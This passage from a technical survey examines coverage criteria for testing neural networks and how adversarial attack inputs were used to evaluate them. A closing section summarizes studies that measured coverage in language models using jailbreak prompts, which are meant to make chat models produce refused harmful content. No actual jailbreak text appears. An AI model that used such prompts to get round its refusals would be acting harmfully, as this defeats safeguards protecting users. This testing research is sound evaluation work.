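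The threshold strongly affects NC. Pei and colleagues mostly generated tests with $t = 0$ but used $t = 0.75$ to compare NC with code coverage. Where layers had outputs in different ranges, they first rescaled each layer's outputs so that the smallest became 0 and the largest became 1. The most active neuron in a rescaled layer has the value 1 even if its response is weak, so every test covers at least one neuron in that layer. With $t = 0.75$, all 10,000 MNIST test images together covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three LeNet networks. Sun, Huang and colleagues (*Testing Deep Neural Networks*, 2018) remark that a few training inputs are enough for 100% coverage, but they count a ReLU neuron as active whenever its sum is not negative. NC figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same threshold and scaling.

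### Ranges, boundaries and rankings

NC records only whether a neuron's output ever exceeded a single threshold. Ma and colleagues proposed finer criteria that compare each neuron's output with its range on the training data. They run the training data through the trained network and record each neuron's lowest and highest outputs, $\mathrm{low}_n$ and $\mathrm{high}_n$. They call the interval between them the neuron's major function region, and everything outside it the corner-case region.

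For k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC), the tester cuts each interval into $k$ equal sections $S_1^n, \dots, S_k^n$ and counts the sections that the tests reach:

$$\mathrm{KMNC}(T, k) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} |\{i : \exists x \in T,\ \phi(x, n) \in S_i^n\}|}{k \cdot |N|}.$$

Suppose each neuron's output in the toy network ranged from 0 to 0.75 in training, and let $k = 10$, so that each section is 0.075 wide. The starting suite covers the first and second sections of $h_1$, the first and tenth of $h_2$, and only the first of $h_3$, so KMNC is 5/30. An inactive neuron still adds its lowest section to KMNC, though it adds nothing to NC.

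Each test produces one output per neuron, so it covers at most one of that neuron's $k$ sections. Full KMNC therefore requires at least $k$ tests, and Ma and colleagues set $k$ to 1,000 and 10,000. In the toy network, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are never active together, so full KMNC requires at least 18 tests even when $k = 10$.

Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) deal with outputs outside the training range. Let $U$ be the set of neurons that some test pushes above $\mathrm{high}_n$, and $L$ the set that some test pushes below $\mathrm{low}_n$. Then

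$$\mathrm{NBC}(T) = \frac{|U| + |L|}{2|N|}, \qquad \mathrm{SNAC}(T) = \frac{|U|}{|N|}.$$

The starting suite stays inside the training range, so both are zero. Ma and colleagues also tried stricter versions, in which an output must leave the range by half or one standard deviation. The names vary between papers. For example, Sun and colleagues use "neuron boundary coverage" for a criterion that counts only outputs above the range, which Ma and colleagues call SNAC.

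Ma and colleagues' other two criteria rank the neurons within each layer. Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that are among the $k$ most active in their layer on at least one test. If $\mathrm{top}_k(x, i)$ is the set of the $k$ most active neurons in layer $i$ on input $x$, and the network has $l$ layers, then

$$\mathrm{TKNC}(T, k) = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{x \in T} \bigcup_{i=1}^{l} \mathrm{top}_k(x, i)\right|}{|N|}.$$

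For the starting suite with $k = 1$ this is 2/3, since $h_1$ leads on one test and $h_2$ on the other.

The number of top-k neuron patterns takes all the layers together. A test's pattern is the sequence of its top-k sets from the first layer to the last, and the criterion counts the different patterns in the suite:

$$\mathrm{TKNP}(T, k) = |\{(\mathrm{top}_k(x, 1), \dots, \mathrm{top}_k(x, l)) : x \in T\}|.$$

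This measure is a raw count, not a proportion, and in a large network it can be close to the number of tests. Ma and colleagues ran 5,000 ordinary photographs through VGG-19, an image classifier with 25 layers by their count, and obtained 4,999 patterns with $k = 1$.

### Surprise coverage

All these criteria sort outputs into a few categories and discard the exact values, so a neuron that barely leaves its training range counts the same as one that goes far beyond it. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) proposed measuring how far the whole network's response to an input is from its responses in training. The method collects the neurons' outputs into a vector $\alpha(x)$, the activation trace, and compares it with the traces of the training inputs in one of two ways.

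Likelihood-based surprise (LSA) estimates how common such a trace was in training. Kernel density estimation places a small bell-shaped bump $K_H$ on each of the $m$ training traces and averages the bumps. The surprise is the negative logarithm of the result:

$$\mathrm{LSA}(x) = -\log\left(\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} K_H(\alpha(x) - \alpha(x_i))\right).$$

Kim and colleagues calculate this for one chosen layer, because doing so for every neuron at once is infeasible.

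Distance-based surprise (DSA) works only for classifiers. It first finds the training input $x_a$ with the nearest trace among those that the network puts in the same class as $x$. It then finds $x_b$, the nearest neighbour of $x_a$ in any other class, and divides the two distances:

$$\mathrm{DSA}(x) = \frac{\|\alpha(x) - \alpha(x_a)\|}{\|\alpha(x_a) - \alpha(x_b)\|}.$$

A high value means that the input is far from the known examples of its predicted class, relative to the gap between classes.

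To turn either measure into a coverage criterion, the tester picks an upper bound $U$ (a number here, not the set in the NBC formula), cuts the interval from 0 to $U$ into $n$ equal buckets, and reports the share of buckets that contain at least one test:

$$\mathrm{SC}(T) = \frac{1}{n}\left|\left\{i : \exists x \in T,\ \mathrm{SA}(x) \in \left(U\tfrac{i-1}{n},\ U\tfrac{i}{n}\right]\right\}\right|,$$

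where SA is either LSA or DSA. The bound is necessary because an input can be arbitrarily surprising. A picture of a traffic sign would greatly surprise a classifier of animal photographs without being a useful test of it. But the choice of bound is a matter of judgement. Kim and colleagues chose theirs by hand, and for LSA their bounds ranged from 5 for one steering network to 2,000 for an MNIST network.

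### What a criterion needs

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* sets out three properties that a coverage criterion must have for testers to rely on it:

- **Monotonicity.** Adding tests never lowers coverage. If every test in suite $X$ is also in suite $Y$, then $f(X) \le f(Y)$.
- **Order independence.** The same set of tests gets the same score in whatever order the tester runs them.
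- **A known maximum.** The tester can tell how much remains to be covered, and so when to stop.

The review objects that Neural Coverage (NLC), a 2023 criterion built on variances and covariances, can fall when tests are added, has no maximum, and depends on the order of the tests if those that lower the score are discarded. The variance of one neuron's outputs has the same problems, although it seems a plausible measure because varied tests should produce varied outputs. Two tests with outputs of +10 and −10 have a variance of 100. Adding two more, with outputs of +5 and −5, lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger suite tests everything the smaller one did. If the tester discards tests that lower the score, running the tests at ±10 first gives 100, and running those at ±5 first gives 62.5.

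NC, KMNC, NBC, SNAC, top-k neuron coverage and surprise coverage have all three properties. Each test covers a set of targets, and the suite's score depends only on the union of these sets. Adding a test cannot shrink the union, the order of the tests does not affect it, and it cannot exceed the full list of targets. The tester has to fix the training ranges and the surprise bound beforehand. The count of top-k patterns is also monotone and independent of order, but its theoretical maximum in a deep network is too large to be a useful goal.

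Adding attack inputs to a test suite either raises its coverage or leaves it unchanged, as adding any other inputs would.

Tests may be unable to reach a criterion's maximum even when it is known. A ReLU neuron never outputs less than 0, so if its lowest output in training was 0, no test can produce a lower one. This is true of all three neurons in the toy network, so NBC cannot exceed 1/2. Something similar seems to happen in real networks. In Kim and colleagues' measurements on Dave-2, a network that steers a car, SNAC was twice NBC on every suite, apart from rounding. The two formulas give this ratio only when no neuron's output falls below its training minimum.

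### Targets that take two inputs

A tester can check each of these targets one input at a time. Each target concerns a neuron's output, its rank in its layer, or the distance of a trace from the training data, and none shows whether one neuron affects another. Sun and colleagues designed criteria to test this, modeled on modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which avionics guidance uses for the most critical software.

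MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Sun and colleagues give the example of a program that acts if $a > 3$ or $b = 0$, provided that $c \neq 4$. Showing the effect of the first condition takes two tests in which $b$ is not 0 and $c$ is not 4, one with $a > 3$ and one with $a \leq 3$. The program acts only in the first test, and only the first condition differs between the two. Four well-chosen tests are enough to do this for all three conditions.

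In the version for neural networks, the condition is a neuron in one layer and the decision is a neuron in the next, though the full definitions also allow groups of neurons. Each such pair is a target, and covering it takes two inputs. For sign-sign (SS) coverage, the condition neuron must switch on or off between the two inputs while every other neuron in its layer keeps its on/off state, and the decision neuron must switch too. Three other criteria replace one or both switches with a significant change in value, with "significant" defined by the tester, for instance as at least a doubling.

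| Criterion | Condition neuron | Rest of its layer | Decision neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign (SS) | Switches | No neuron switches | Switches |
| Sign-value (SV) | Switches | No neuron switches | Changes in value without switching |
| Value-sign (VS) | Changes in value without switching | No neuron switches | Switches |
| Value-value (VV) | Changes in value without switching | No neuron switches | Changes in value without switching |

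The coverage is the share of neuron pairs for which the suite contains two suitable inputs. There are many more pairs than neurons. One of Sun and colleagues' MNIST networks, with hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons, has 152 hidden neurons but 67 × 22 + 22 × 63 = 2,860 pairs in adjacent hidden layers. Full SS coverage also guarantees full neuron coverage at the zero threshold, since a neuron that switches between two inputs is active on one of them, but full neuron coverage does not guarantee full SS coverage.

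SS coverage is still weaker evidence of cause and effect than MC/DC, as Sun and colleagues' own worked example shows. They use the small network from Huang and colleagues' survey, whose third hidden neuron has weights −1 and 1. The decision neuron in the next layer has weights 2, −7 and 1. On two inputs, the sums before ReLU are:

| Input | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Decision neuron |
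|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 |

Sun and colleagues count a sum of zero as on, so only the first neuron in its layer switches. The decision neuron also switches, so the pair counts as covered. However, switching off the first neuron lowers the decision neuron's sum by only 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, which would leave the sum at 0 and the neuron still on. The decision neuron switches because the second neuron's output, which has a weight of −7, rises from 0 to 2 and brings the sum down to −14. SS coverage allows this because it keeps the other neurons from switching but lets their values change.

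### Why pairs need their own generators

An attack changes the input and so changes the outputs of many neurons at once. The single-input criteria count any output that falls in a region not yet covered, so an attack can raise coverage as a by-product. Ma and colleagues built no generator for their criteria and used attacks instead, including the FGSM and the JSMA. Kim and colleagues did the same for their classifiers.

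An attack is much less likely to cover an SS target, because it has no mechanism for switching one neuron while keeping the others unchanged. On the toy network, the FGSM turns $h_1$ off and $h_2$ on, and the JSMA switches all three neurons, so neither attack input isolates a neuron when paired with its own seed. A suite may still contain a suitable pair by chance. For example, the JSMA input differs from the other starting test, (0.2, 0.9), only in the state of $h_3$.

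Sun and colleagues therefore wrote two generators that search for the pairs directly. The first uses linear programming, a standard method for optimizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. It relies on a ReLU network being linear as long as no neuron switches. Starting from an input $x_1$, the generator records which neurons are on and writes this pattern as constraints. If a neuron is on, its sum must be at least zero and its output must equal that sum, and if it is off, its sum must be negative and its output must be zero. The generator reverses the constraints for the neurons that should switch, keeps those for the neurons that should not, and uses the solver to find the nearest input that satisfies them all.

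Suppose we want to switch only $h_3$ in the toy network, starting from (0.6, 0.5). The constraints are that $x_1 - x_2$ stays positive and $x_1 + x_2$ reaches at least 1.2. The smallest change that satisfies them raises both inputs by 0.05, to (0.65, 0.55). The network classifies this input as A, which is correct. (The toy network has a single hidden layer, so the example covers only the condition neuron's half of the SS requirement.)

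The method finds a suitable pair for a given pattern whenever one exists, but it is slow for networks with millions of neurons and does not work with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. On ten small MNIST networks, it covered between 86.7% and 100% of the SS targets, and between 5.8% and 18.9% of the resulting pairs included an adversarial example. Unlike the usual search, this one aims for coverage and finds adversarial examples as a by-product.

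For larger networks, Sun and colleagues use a gradient search with no such guarantee. It takes an input $x_1$ from the data and uses the FGSM to produce the first candidate for $x_2$. The search then adjusts $x_2$, which the FGSM alone cannot do. If too many other neurons have switched, it moves $x_2$ back along the gradient, and otherwise it moves $x_2$ further out. It adjusts the step size by binary search and gives up on $x_1$ after a fixed number of steps.

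### Rewarding activation directly

Generators can aim at the simple criteria too. DeepXplore, Pei and colleagues' tool, tests several networks together, starting from an input that all of them put in class $c$. It picks one network $F_j$ at random, chooses a neuron $n$ that no test has yet activated, and changes the input by gradient ascent to increase

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] + \lambda_2\, \phi(x, n),$$

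where $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to class $c$. The first two terms keep the other networks confident in class $c$ and make $F_j$ less so, which should lead to a disagreement. The last term increases with the output of the chosen neuron, and $\lambda_2$ sets how much it counts.

On MNIST, Pei and colleagues compared $\lambda_2 = 1$ with $\lambda_2 = 0$ in three runs of 2,000 seeds. The coverage term raised NC by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points. The generated images also differed more from their seeds, but the number of disagreements fell by 10% to 14%. As the formula is written, the term gives the search no direction while a ReLU neuron's sum is negative, because the neuron's output and gradient are both zero. The term starts to help once the output is positive but still below a positive threshold.

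An attack's loss has no term for neuron coverage. It depends on hidden neurons only through their effect on the class scores, so a neuron with no effect on the label, such as $h_3$ in the toy network, has no influence on the FGSM. From the seed (0.6, 0.5), the FGSM lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$ by the same amount. Their sum stays at 1.1, or falls if clipping occurs, so $h_3$ remains off for every value of $\epsilon$. The JSMA turns $h_3$ on only because it raises $x_2$ and leaves $x_1$ unchanged.

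### Coverage on the toy network

We add one test at a time to the starting suite and compare the results. The candidates are the two attack inputs from the previous section and (0.9, 0.5), an ordinary input that the network correctly classifies as A.

| Test added | Hidden outputs | Result | NC, $t = 0$ | KMNC, $k = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 2/3 | 5/30 |
| FGSM, (0.5, 0.6) | (0, 0.1, 0) | Fails | 2/3 | 6/30 |
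| JSMA, (0.6, 0.65) | (0, 0.05, 0.05) | Fails | 3/3 | 5/30 |
| Ordinary, (0.9, 0.5) | (0.4, 0, 0.2) | Passes | 3/3 | 7/30 |

The JSMA input adds more coverage than the FGSM input under NC, because it activates $h_3$ for the first time. The order reverses under KMNC, because the FGSM input takes $h_2$ into a new section, whereas the JSMA input's outputs of 0.05 fall in sections that the suite had already reached. The criteria rank the two failing tests differently even though both failures come from the same misplaced boundary. The passing test adds at least as much coverage as either failing test under both criteria.

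The ranking also depends on the settings. With $k = 20$, an output of 0.05 falls in a new section for both $h_2$ and $h_3$, and the JSMA input overtakes the FGSM input, 7/60 to 6/60. The passing test also reaches 7/60. If the tester instead calculates NC with rescaled outputs and a threshold of 0.75, the JSMA input still covers $h_3$ but (0.9, 0.5) no longer does. However, (0.9, 0.8) also covers $h_3$, and the network classifies that input correctly too.

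None of the three added tests pushes a neuron's output outside its training range, so NBC and SNAC stay at zero. A tester could raise both by adding (1, 0), on which $h_1$ outputs 1. That gives an SNAC of 1/3 and an NBC of 1/6, and the network classifies this input correctly too.

Surprise does distinguish the attack inputs from the ordinary one in this example. If the two starting tests were the only training data, DSA would be 0.85 for the FGSM input, 0.92 for the JSMA input and 0.51 for the ordinary one. But surprise coverage, with a bound of 1 and ten buckets, would rise from 0/10 to 1/10 whichever input was added, because each fills one empty bucket.

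## Experiments in which attack inputs raised coverage

Ma and colleagues compared test suites with and without attack inputs on five image classifiers, which ranged from 52 to 94,059 neurons. In later evaluations, researchers copied much of this design, including the choice of attacks.

### Digits and photographs

Three of the networks were LeNets for reading digits: LeNet-1 with 52 neurons, LeNet-4 with 148 and LeNet-5 with 268. Ma and colleagues took the neurons' output ranges from the 60,000 MNIST training images, then measured the coverage of the 10,000 test images. For each network they also generated 10,000 attack inputs with each of four attacks: the FGSM, BIM, the JSMA, and Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W). They added one set at a time to the test images and measured the coverage of the combined 20,000. LeNet-4 gave these results:

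| Criterion | Test images | With FGSM | With BIM | With JSMA | With C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMNC, $k = 10{,}000$ | 39.7% | 49.7% | 50.2% | 52.3% | 50.1% |
| NBC | 9.1% | 12.2% | 13.9% | 16.2% | 10.5% |
| SNAC | 13.5% | 16.2% | 18.9% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| Top-1 neuron coverage | 62.2% | 63.5% | 64.9% | 66.2% | 64.9% |
| Top-1 patterns | 787 | 1,210 | 1,140 | 1,395 | 1,389 |

In a network this small, the percentages represent small numbers of neurons. The test images alone push 20 neurons above their training range. Adding the FGSM inputs brings the number to 24, and adding the JSMA inputs brings it to 41. Comparing NBC with SNAC shows that the FGSM inputs also push five more neurons below their range, while the JSMA inputs push no more below it, probably because the JSMA usually turns its chosen pixels fully white. When Ma and colleagues required an output to exceed the range by a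 standard deviation, only one neuron qualified with or without the FGSM inputs, and three did with the JSMA inputs.

The other two networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, classify ImageNet photographs. Here the starting suite had 5,000 images, and each attack added another 5,000. Ma and colleagues could not get the JSMA to run on either network, and suggest that the size of the data and the complexity of the models were to blame. The FGSM did run:

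| Criterion | VGG-19, photographs | VGG-19, with FGSM | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, with FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMNC, $k = 10{,}000$ | 13.5% | 18.8% | 22.8% | 29.3% |
| NBC | 2.8% | 8.7% | 4.1% | 6.9% |
| SNAC | 4.6% | 10.5% | 4.7% | 7.0% |
| Top-1 neuron coverage | 58.8% | 61.5% | 26.8% | 30.3% |

Ma and colleagues measured neuron coverage at thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75 on both image datasets, and adding attack inputs barely changed it. They attribute this to using one threshold for neurons whose typical outputs differ widely, and to rescaling each layer's outputs, which hides differences in output strength from one input to another.

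### From attack inputs to defects

Ma and colleagues argue that attack inputs expose a network's defects and also raise coverage, so tests designed to raise coverage should have a better chance of finding defects. They caution that, as with ordinary software, higher coverage under their criteria does not necessarily mean that the tests will find new defects.

The caveat matters because the experiment tests the converse of the conclusion. Inputs chosen to make the network fail raised coverage, but a tester who uses a criterion hopes that inputs chosen to raise coverage will make the network fail. As the toy network showed, an input can raise coverage without causing a failure. *DeepGauge* also gives no success rates for the attacks, so a reader cannot tell how many of the 10,000 inputs in each set were adversarial examples.

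Ma and colleagues criticize neuron coverage because it barely changes when attack inputs are added. This criticism has a related weakness, since it assumes that a good criterion must change with such inputs. Someone who trusted neuron coverage could read the same figures as evidence that attack inputs activate few new neurons.

Ma and colleagues describe C&W as arguably the most successful of the four attacks relative to the size of its changes. But its 10,000 inputs pushed no additional neurons above their ranges on LeNet-4 or LeNet-5, and on VGG-19 they raised SNAC only from 4.6% to 4.7%. Ma and colleagues suggest that C&W's smaller perturbations cause smaller changes inside the network. If so, boundary coverage depends on how much an attack changes neuron outputs, which need not match how often the network fails.

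### Twice as many inputs

Each enlarged suite had twice as many inputs as the original, and adding inputs never lowers coverage under these criteria. Ma and colleagues report no comparison with adding 10,000 more natural digits or 10,000 digits altered by random noise, so some of the rise in coverage may come simply from having more inputs.

The effect of test-set size is clearest in the count of top-k patterns, which in a large network nearly equals the number of inputs. On ResNet-50, adding 5,000 FGSM inputs to the 5,000 photographs raises the count from 4,999 to 9,998. Adding another 5,000 ordinary photographs instead would presumably have raised it almost as much.

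KMNC with $k = 10{,}000$ also depends on the number of inputs, because each input reaches at most one section per neuron. If a neuron's outputs were spread evenly over its range, 10,000 inputs would reach about 63% of the sections and 20,000 would reach about 86%, even without an attack. Real outputs bunch together, so the actual figures are lower, but coverage still rises with more inputs. On ResNet-50, FGSM, BIM and C&W raise KMNC from 22.8% to 29.3%, 29.6% and 29.4%, respectively. The three attacks disturb the network to very different degrees but give nearly the same result, as one would expect if the number of inputs caused most of the increase.

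On LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, adding 10,000 more ordinary digits would probably have raised SNAC more than the FGSM inputs did, and about as much as the JSMA inputs did. This rough estimate assumes that the test digits resemble the training digits. The image that produces a neuron's highest output is then equally likely to be any of the 70,000 training and test images, so the chance that it is a test image, and therefore the expected SNAC, is one in seven, or 14.3%. The actual SNAC of the test images is close to this on LeNet-4 (13.5%) and LeNet-5 (14.9%), though not on the tiny LeNet-1 (38.5%). With 10,000 more ordinary digits, the expected SNAC would be 20,000 in 80,000, or 25%. The FGSM inputs raised SNAC only to 16.2% on LeNet-4 and 16.4% on LeNet-5, while the JSMA inputs raised it to 27.7% and 23.5%.

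However, suite size alone cannot explain the result on VGG-19, where the FGSM inputs tripled NBC, from 2.8% to 8.7%. Doubling a suite with more images of the same kind can at most double its expected coverage, because the second half should cover no more than the first. The FGSM inputs must therefore have pushed neurons out of range more often than ordinary photographs do. This does not show that the gradient was responsible, since random noise with the same $\epsilon$ might have had a similar effect.

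### Detecting attack inputs by surprise

Kim and colleagues complained that evaluations of coverage had concentrated on showing a correlation with adversarial examples and neglected whether the criteria could guide actual testing. Their own experiments on surprise still relied heavily on attacks. In one experiment without attacks, they sorted the ordinary test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 by surprise and found that the networks were less accurate on the more surprising ones.

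They then tested whether surprise could distinguish attack inputs from ordinary images. For each collection, they generated 10,000 inputs from the 10,000 test images with each of five attacks: the FGSM, the JSMA, C&W and two versions of BIM. BIM-A stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image, while BIM-B continues for a fixed number of steps. For each attack, they trained a simple detector on the surprise values of 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 attack inputs, and tested it on the rest. They scored each detector by ROC-AUC, the probability that it rates a random attack input as more suspicious than a random ordinary image (50% for guessing).

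| Distance-based surprise, all neurons | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.3% | 99.4% | 97.0% | 97.1% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.8% | 72.9% | 71.7% | 89.0% | 92.8% |

Measuring surprise in a single layer sometimes worked better, but the best layer depended on the attack. For example, likelihood-based surprise detected FGSM inputs to the CIFAR-10 network with a score of 93.3% in an early layer but only 59.3% in the deepest layer. In the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, C&W inputs scored 38.0%, which is worse than guessing, because they were less surprising there than ordinary digits.

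These detectors separate altered images from unaltered ones, which is different from separating failures from correct answers. A digit with random noise added might also be surprising, even if the network still classifies it correctly. Kim and colleagues did not include such images, so the high scores do not show that surprise detects failures.

### Surprise coverage, one attack at a time

In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues measured coverage while adding attack inputs to the 10,000 test images in steps of 1,000. Each step kept the inputs from the previous ones. On MNIST, coverage rose as follows (in %):

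| Criterion | Test images | + FGSM | + BIM-A | + BIM-B | + JSMA | + C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise coverage, likelihood-based | 29.5 | 34.9 | 37.1 | 56.3 | 61.9 | 62.0 |
| Surprise coverage, distance-based | 46.0 | 56.1 | 65.0 | 67.2 | 70.9 | 72.3 |
| NC, $t = 0.5$ | 42.7 | 42.7 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 45.5 |
| KMNC, $k = 1{,}000$ | 68.4 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 75.8 | 77.3 | 77.4 |
| SNAC | 10.9 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 53.3 | 57.3 | 57.3 |

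Kim and colleagues concluded that surprise coverage correlates with the other criteria except neuron coverage. Their experiment also makes the effect of suite size easier to judge fairly than *DeepGauge* does, because each step adds only a tenth as many inputs as the original suite. Returns diminish as a suite grows, so 1,000 more ordinary digits should add no more than a tenth of what the first 10,000 covered. That limit is 4.6 percentage points for distance-based surprise coverage and 1.1 for SNAC. The FGSM inputs added 10.1 and 8.5 points respectively, so size cannot account for either rise. It could account for the rise in KMNC, which was 2.5 points against a limit of 6.8.

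The figures for the JSMA are harder to interpret because its inputs were added fourth, so the figures include only coverage that the three earlier sets had missed. Its 1,000 inputs added 5.6 points to likelihood-based surprise coverage and 3.7 to distance-based surprise coverage, and would have added at least as much if they had come first.

The two versions of BIM caused failures equally often but raised coverage by different amounts. Before any retraining, the MNIST network classified 9.38% of the inputs correctly under either version, and the CIFAR-10 network classified none correctly. On MNIST, BIM-A did not raise SNAC above the level reached with the FGSM, while BIM-B raised it by 34 points. On CIFAR-10, SNAC rose from 13.7% to 13.8% with BIM-A and then to 47.1% with BIM-B. The difference in coverage most likely comes from the extra steps that BIM-B takes after the network has already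 failed.

Kim and colleagues' last experiment tested whether surprise could guide the choice of inputs for retraining. They divided the attack inputs into four overlapping ranges of surprise, from the lowest quarter of the scale up to the full scale. For each range, they trained the network for five more passes on 100 randomly chosen inputs, then measured its accuracy on all the inputs from the same attack. On FGSM inputs for MNIST, accuracy started at 11.65%. With distance-based surprise, it rose to 15.60% after training on inputs from the lowest quarter and to 27.69% with inputs from the full range. With likelihood-based surprise, it rose to 25.81% with the lowest quarter but only 23.70% with the full range. The full range gave the best result in 13 of the 23 combinations of network, attack or other generator, and surprise measure.

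Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that surprise can guide retraining. But picking at random from the full range is nearly the same as picking at random from all the attack inputs, since it excludes only those above the upper bound. The experiment suggests that leaving out surprising inputs often does harm, but it does not show that selecting by surprise is better than ignoring it.

### How few tests account for the rise

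Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, used the same four attacks as Ma and colleagues for a different purpose. They wanted to rank unlabelled tests so that people would label the likely failures first. Their method ranks tests by how undecided the network is. If it assigns probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$ to the $N$ classes, the score is

$$\xi = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^2.$$

An input with probabilities (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) scores 0.64 and one with (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) scores 0.34, so a tester would label the first input sooner. The attack inputs provided many failures for testing the ranking.

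Feng and colleagues ranked tests by coverage, which meant working out how many tests were needed to match the whole suite's coverage. On a LeNet-5 for MNIST, the 10,000 test images had an SNAC of 14%, and 35 of them were enough to reach it. Adding 39,705 attack inputs raised SNAC to 22%, which 48 tests were enough to reach. The other 49,657 tests added no further coverage. A rise in SNAC can therefore depend on a few dozen extreme inputs and is very weak evidence about the thousands of others in the suite.

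The rankings are also evidence against inferring defects from coverage. Feng and colleagues scored each ranking by how early the misclassified tests appeared in it, with 1 for the best possible order and 0 for the worst. A random order would score about 0.5. On the suite with attack inputs, their own method scored 0.991. Ranking tests by their individual SNAC, highest first, scored 0.340, and ranking them the same way by neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 scored 0.307. Adding attack inputs had raised the suite's coverage, but a tester who ran the tests in either coverage order would have reached the failures later than one who ran them in random order.

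Attack inputs may somewhat favor the winning method. Successful JSMA inputs tend to lie close to the decision boundary, where the network is often undecided, and $\xi$ measures this indecision. But the method did almost as well on the ordinary test images, scoring 0.984.

### Language models and jailbreak prompts

Evaluations of this kind continued in 2026 on language models. Attacks on these models are often jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to make a chat model produce harmful content it would otherwise refuse.

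The older criteria KMNC, NBC and SNAC are impractical for large language models because they need every neuron's range over the training data. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) found that storing the internal states for 8,000 queries, which amounted to 0.0002% of the training data, took 5.2 terabytes. They kept five criteria: neuron coverage, top-k coverage, top-k patterns, NLC, and TensorFuzz coverage, which counts clusters of similar layer outputs.

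Each experiment added 500 prompts of one kind to a base suite of 1,500 ordinary questions. In the attention layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat, neuron coverage rose by 3.2% with paraphrases of questions already in the suite, by 10.4% with plainly harmful requests, and by 18.9% with jailbreak prompts. The number of top-1 patterns rose by 33.0% with the paraphrases and 33.3% with the jailbreak prompts. Since 500 is a third of 1,500, the number of patterns again grew almost in proportion to the number of inputs.

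Zhou and colleagues also kept the size of the suite fixed by replacing 500 of the ordinary questions with jailbreak prompts. Neuron coverage in the attention layers still rose, by between 5% and 18% across four models. In the other main type of layer, it changed by between −1.9% and +1.1%. So the jailbreak prompts raised coverage even without enlarging the suite, but only in the attention layers. The base suite contained no text of this kind, however, and any other unfamiliar text might have had the same effect.

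Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, compared four ways of enlarging a test suite of harmful requests. Because the base suite was harmful, harmless prompts were the unfamiliar ones. They made four larger suites of equal size, each with one kind of addition: more harmful requests, successful jailbreak prompts, paraphrases, or harmless instructions. They tested three chat models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on two collections of harmful requests, SorryBench and ORBench. The table gives the average rise over the base suite for the five neuron criteria and for six new criteria that the paper proposes.

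| Prompts added | Neuron criteria, SorryBench | Neuron criteria, ORBench | New criteria, SorryBench | New criteria, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | +8.8% | +7.9% | +5.8% | +11.0% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +9.6% | +12.9% | +7.7% | +17.9% |
| Paraphrases | +7.8% | +21.7% | +1.7% | +6.7% |
| Harmless instructions | +21.6% | +43.3% | +0.8% | +2.7% |

On SorryBench, successful jailbreaks raised coverage under the neuron criteria hardly more than the same number of additional harmful requests did. Harmless instructions raised it more than twice as much, although they do not test the model's safety. These results and those of Zhou and colleagues suggest that coverage under the neuron criteria rises mainly when the added prompts are of a kind the base suite lacks.

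The new criteria behave as Wei and colleagues wanted, partly because of how they are constructed. The researchers take the model's internal states on 100 harmful prompts, find the 64 directions along which these states vary most, and measure coverage only along those directions, so harmless prompts have little opportunity to raise it. Like Ma and colleagues in 2018, they judge their criteria by whether successful attacks raise coverage, but they compare the rise with that from an equal number of other prompts.

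Ren and colleagues supplied the other missing control, random noise. They applied seven coverage criteria to five language models on four tasks, and compared merely noisy inputs with inputs that made the models fail. The failing inputs added only 0.32% more coverage than the noisy ones. They conclude that failing inputs raise coverage largely because they are new to the test suite. Lei Ma, who was first author on *DeepGauge*, co-wrote the study.

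## Whether a misclassified attack input reveals a fault

Testers use attack inputs to evaluate coverage criteria because they treat each misclassified input as evidence of a defect. The test shows only that the network's label differs from the label copied from the seed, and either label may be wrong.

### When the copied label is wrong

Too large an $\epsilon$ can cause a false failure. In the toy network, the FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.2$ turns the seed (0.6, 0.5) into (0.4, 0.7). The network correctly classifies the new input as B, but the test fails because the label copied from the seed is still A.

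A wrong copied label can also hide a failure. Suppose (0.4, 0.7) is itself a seed, correctly labelled B. To raise the loss for B, the FGSM brightens $x_1$ and darkens $x_2$, and with $\epsilon = 0.1$ it returns (0.5, 0.6). The test passes because the network still outputs B, although the true class is A. When the FGSM reached the same point from (0.6, 0.5), the test correctly reported a failure. The same network can therefore pass or fail on the same input, depending on the seed.

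Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call an input an invariance adversarial example if its true class has changed but the network's answer has not. They tried to change the true class of MNIST digits by altering each one to resemble a similar digit of another class. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the human readers agreed on a new digit. When no pixel could change by more than 0.3, 21% of the alterations succeeded. At a limit of 0.4, 37% succeeded, or 88% when people altered the images by hand. An image of a 3 became a 5 after only 20 pixels changed, fewer than the 32 that the JSMA changes on average.

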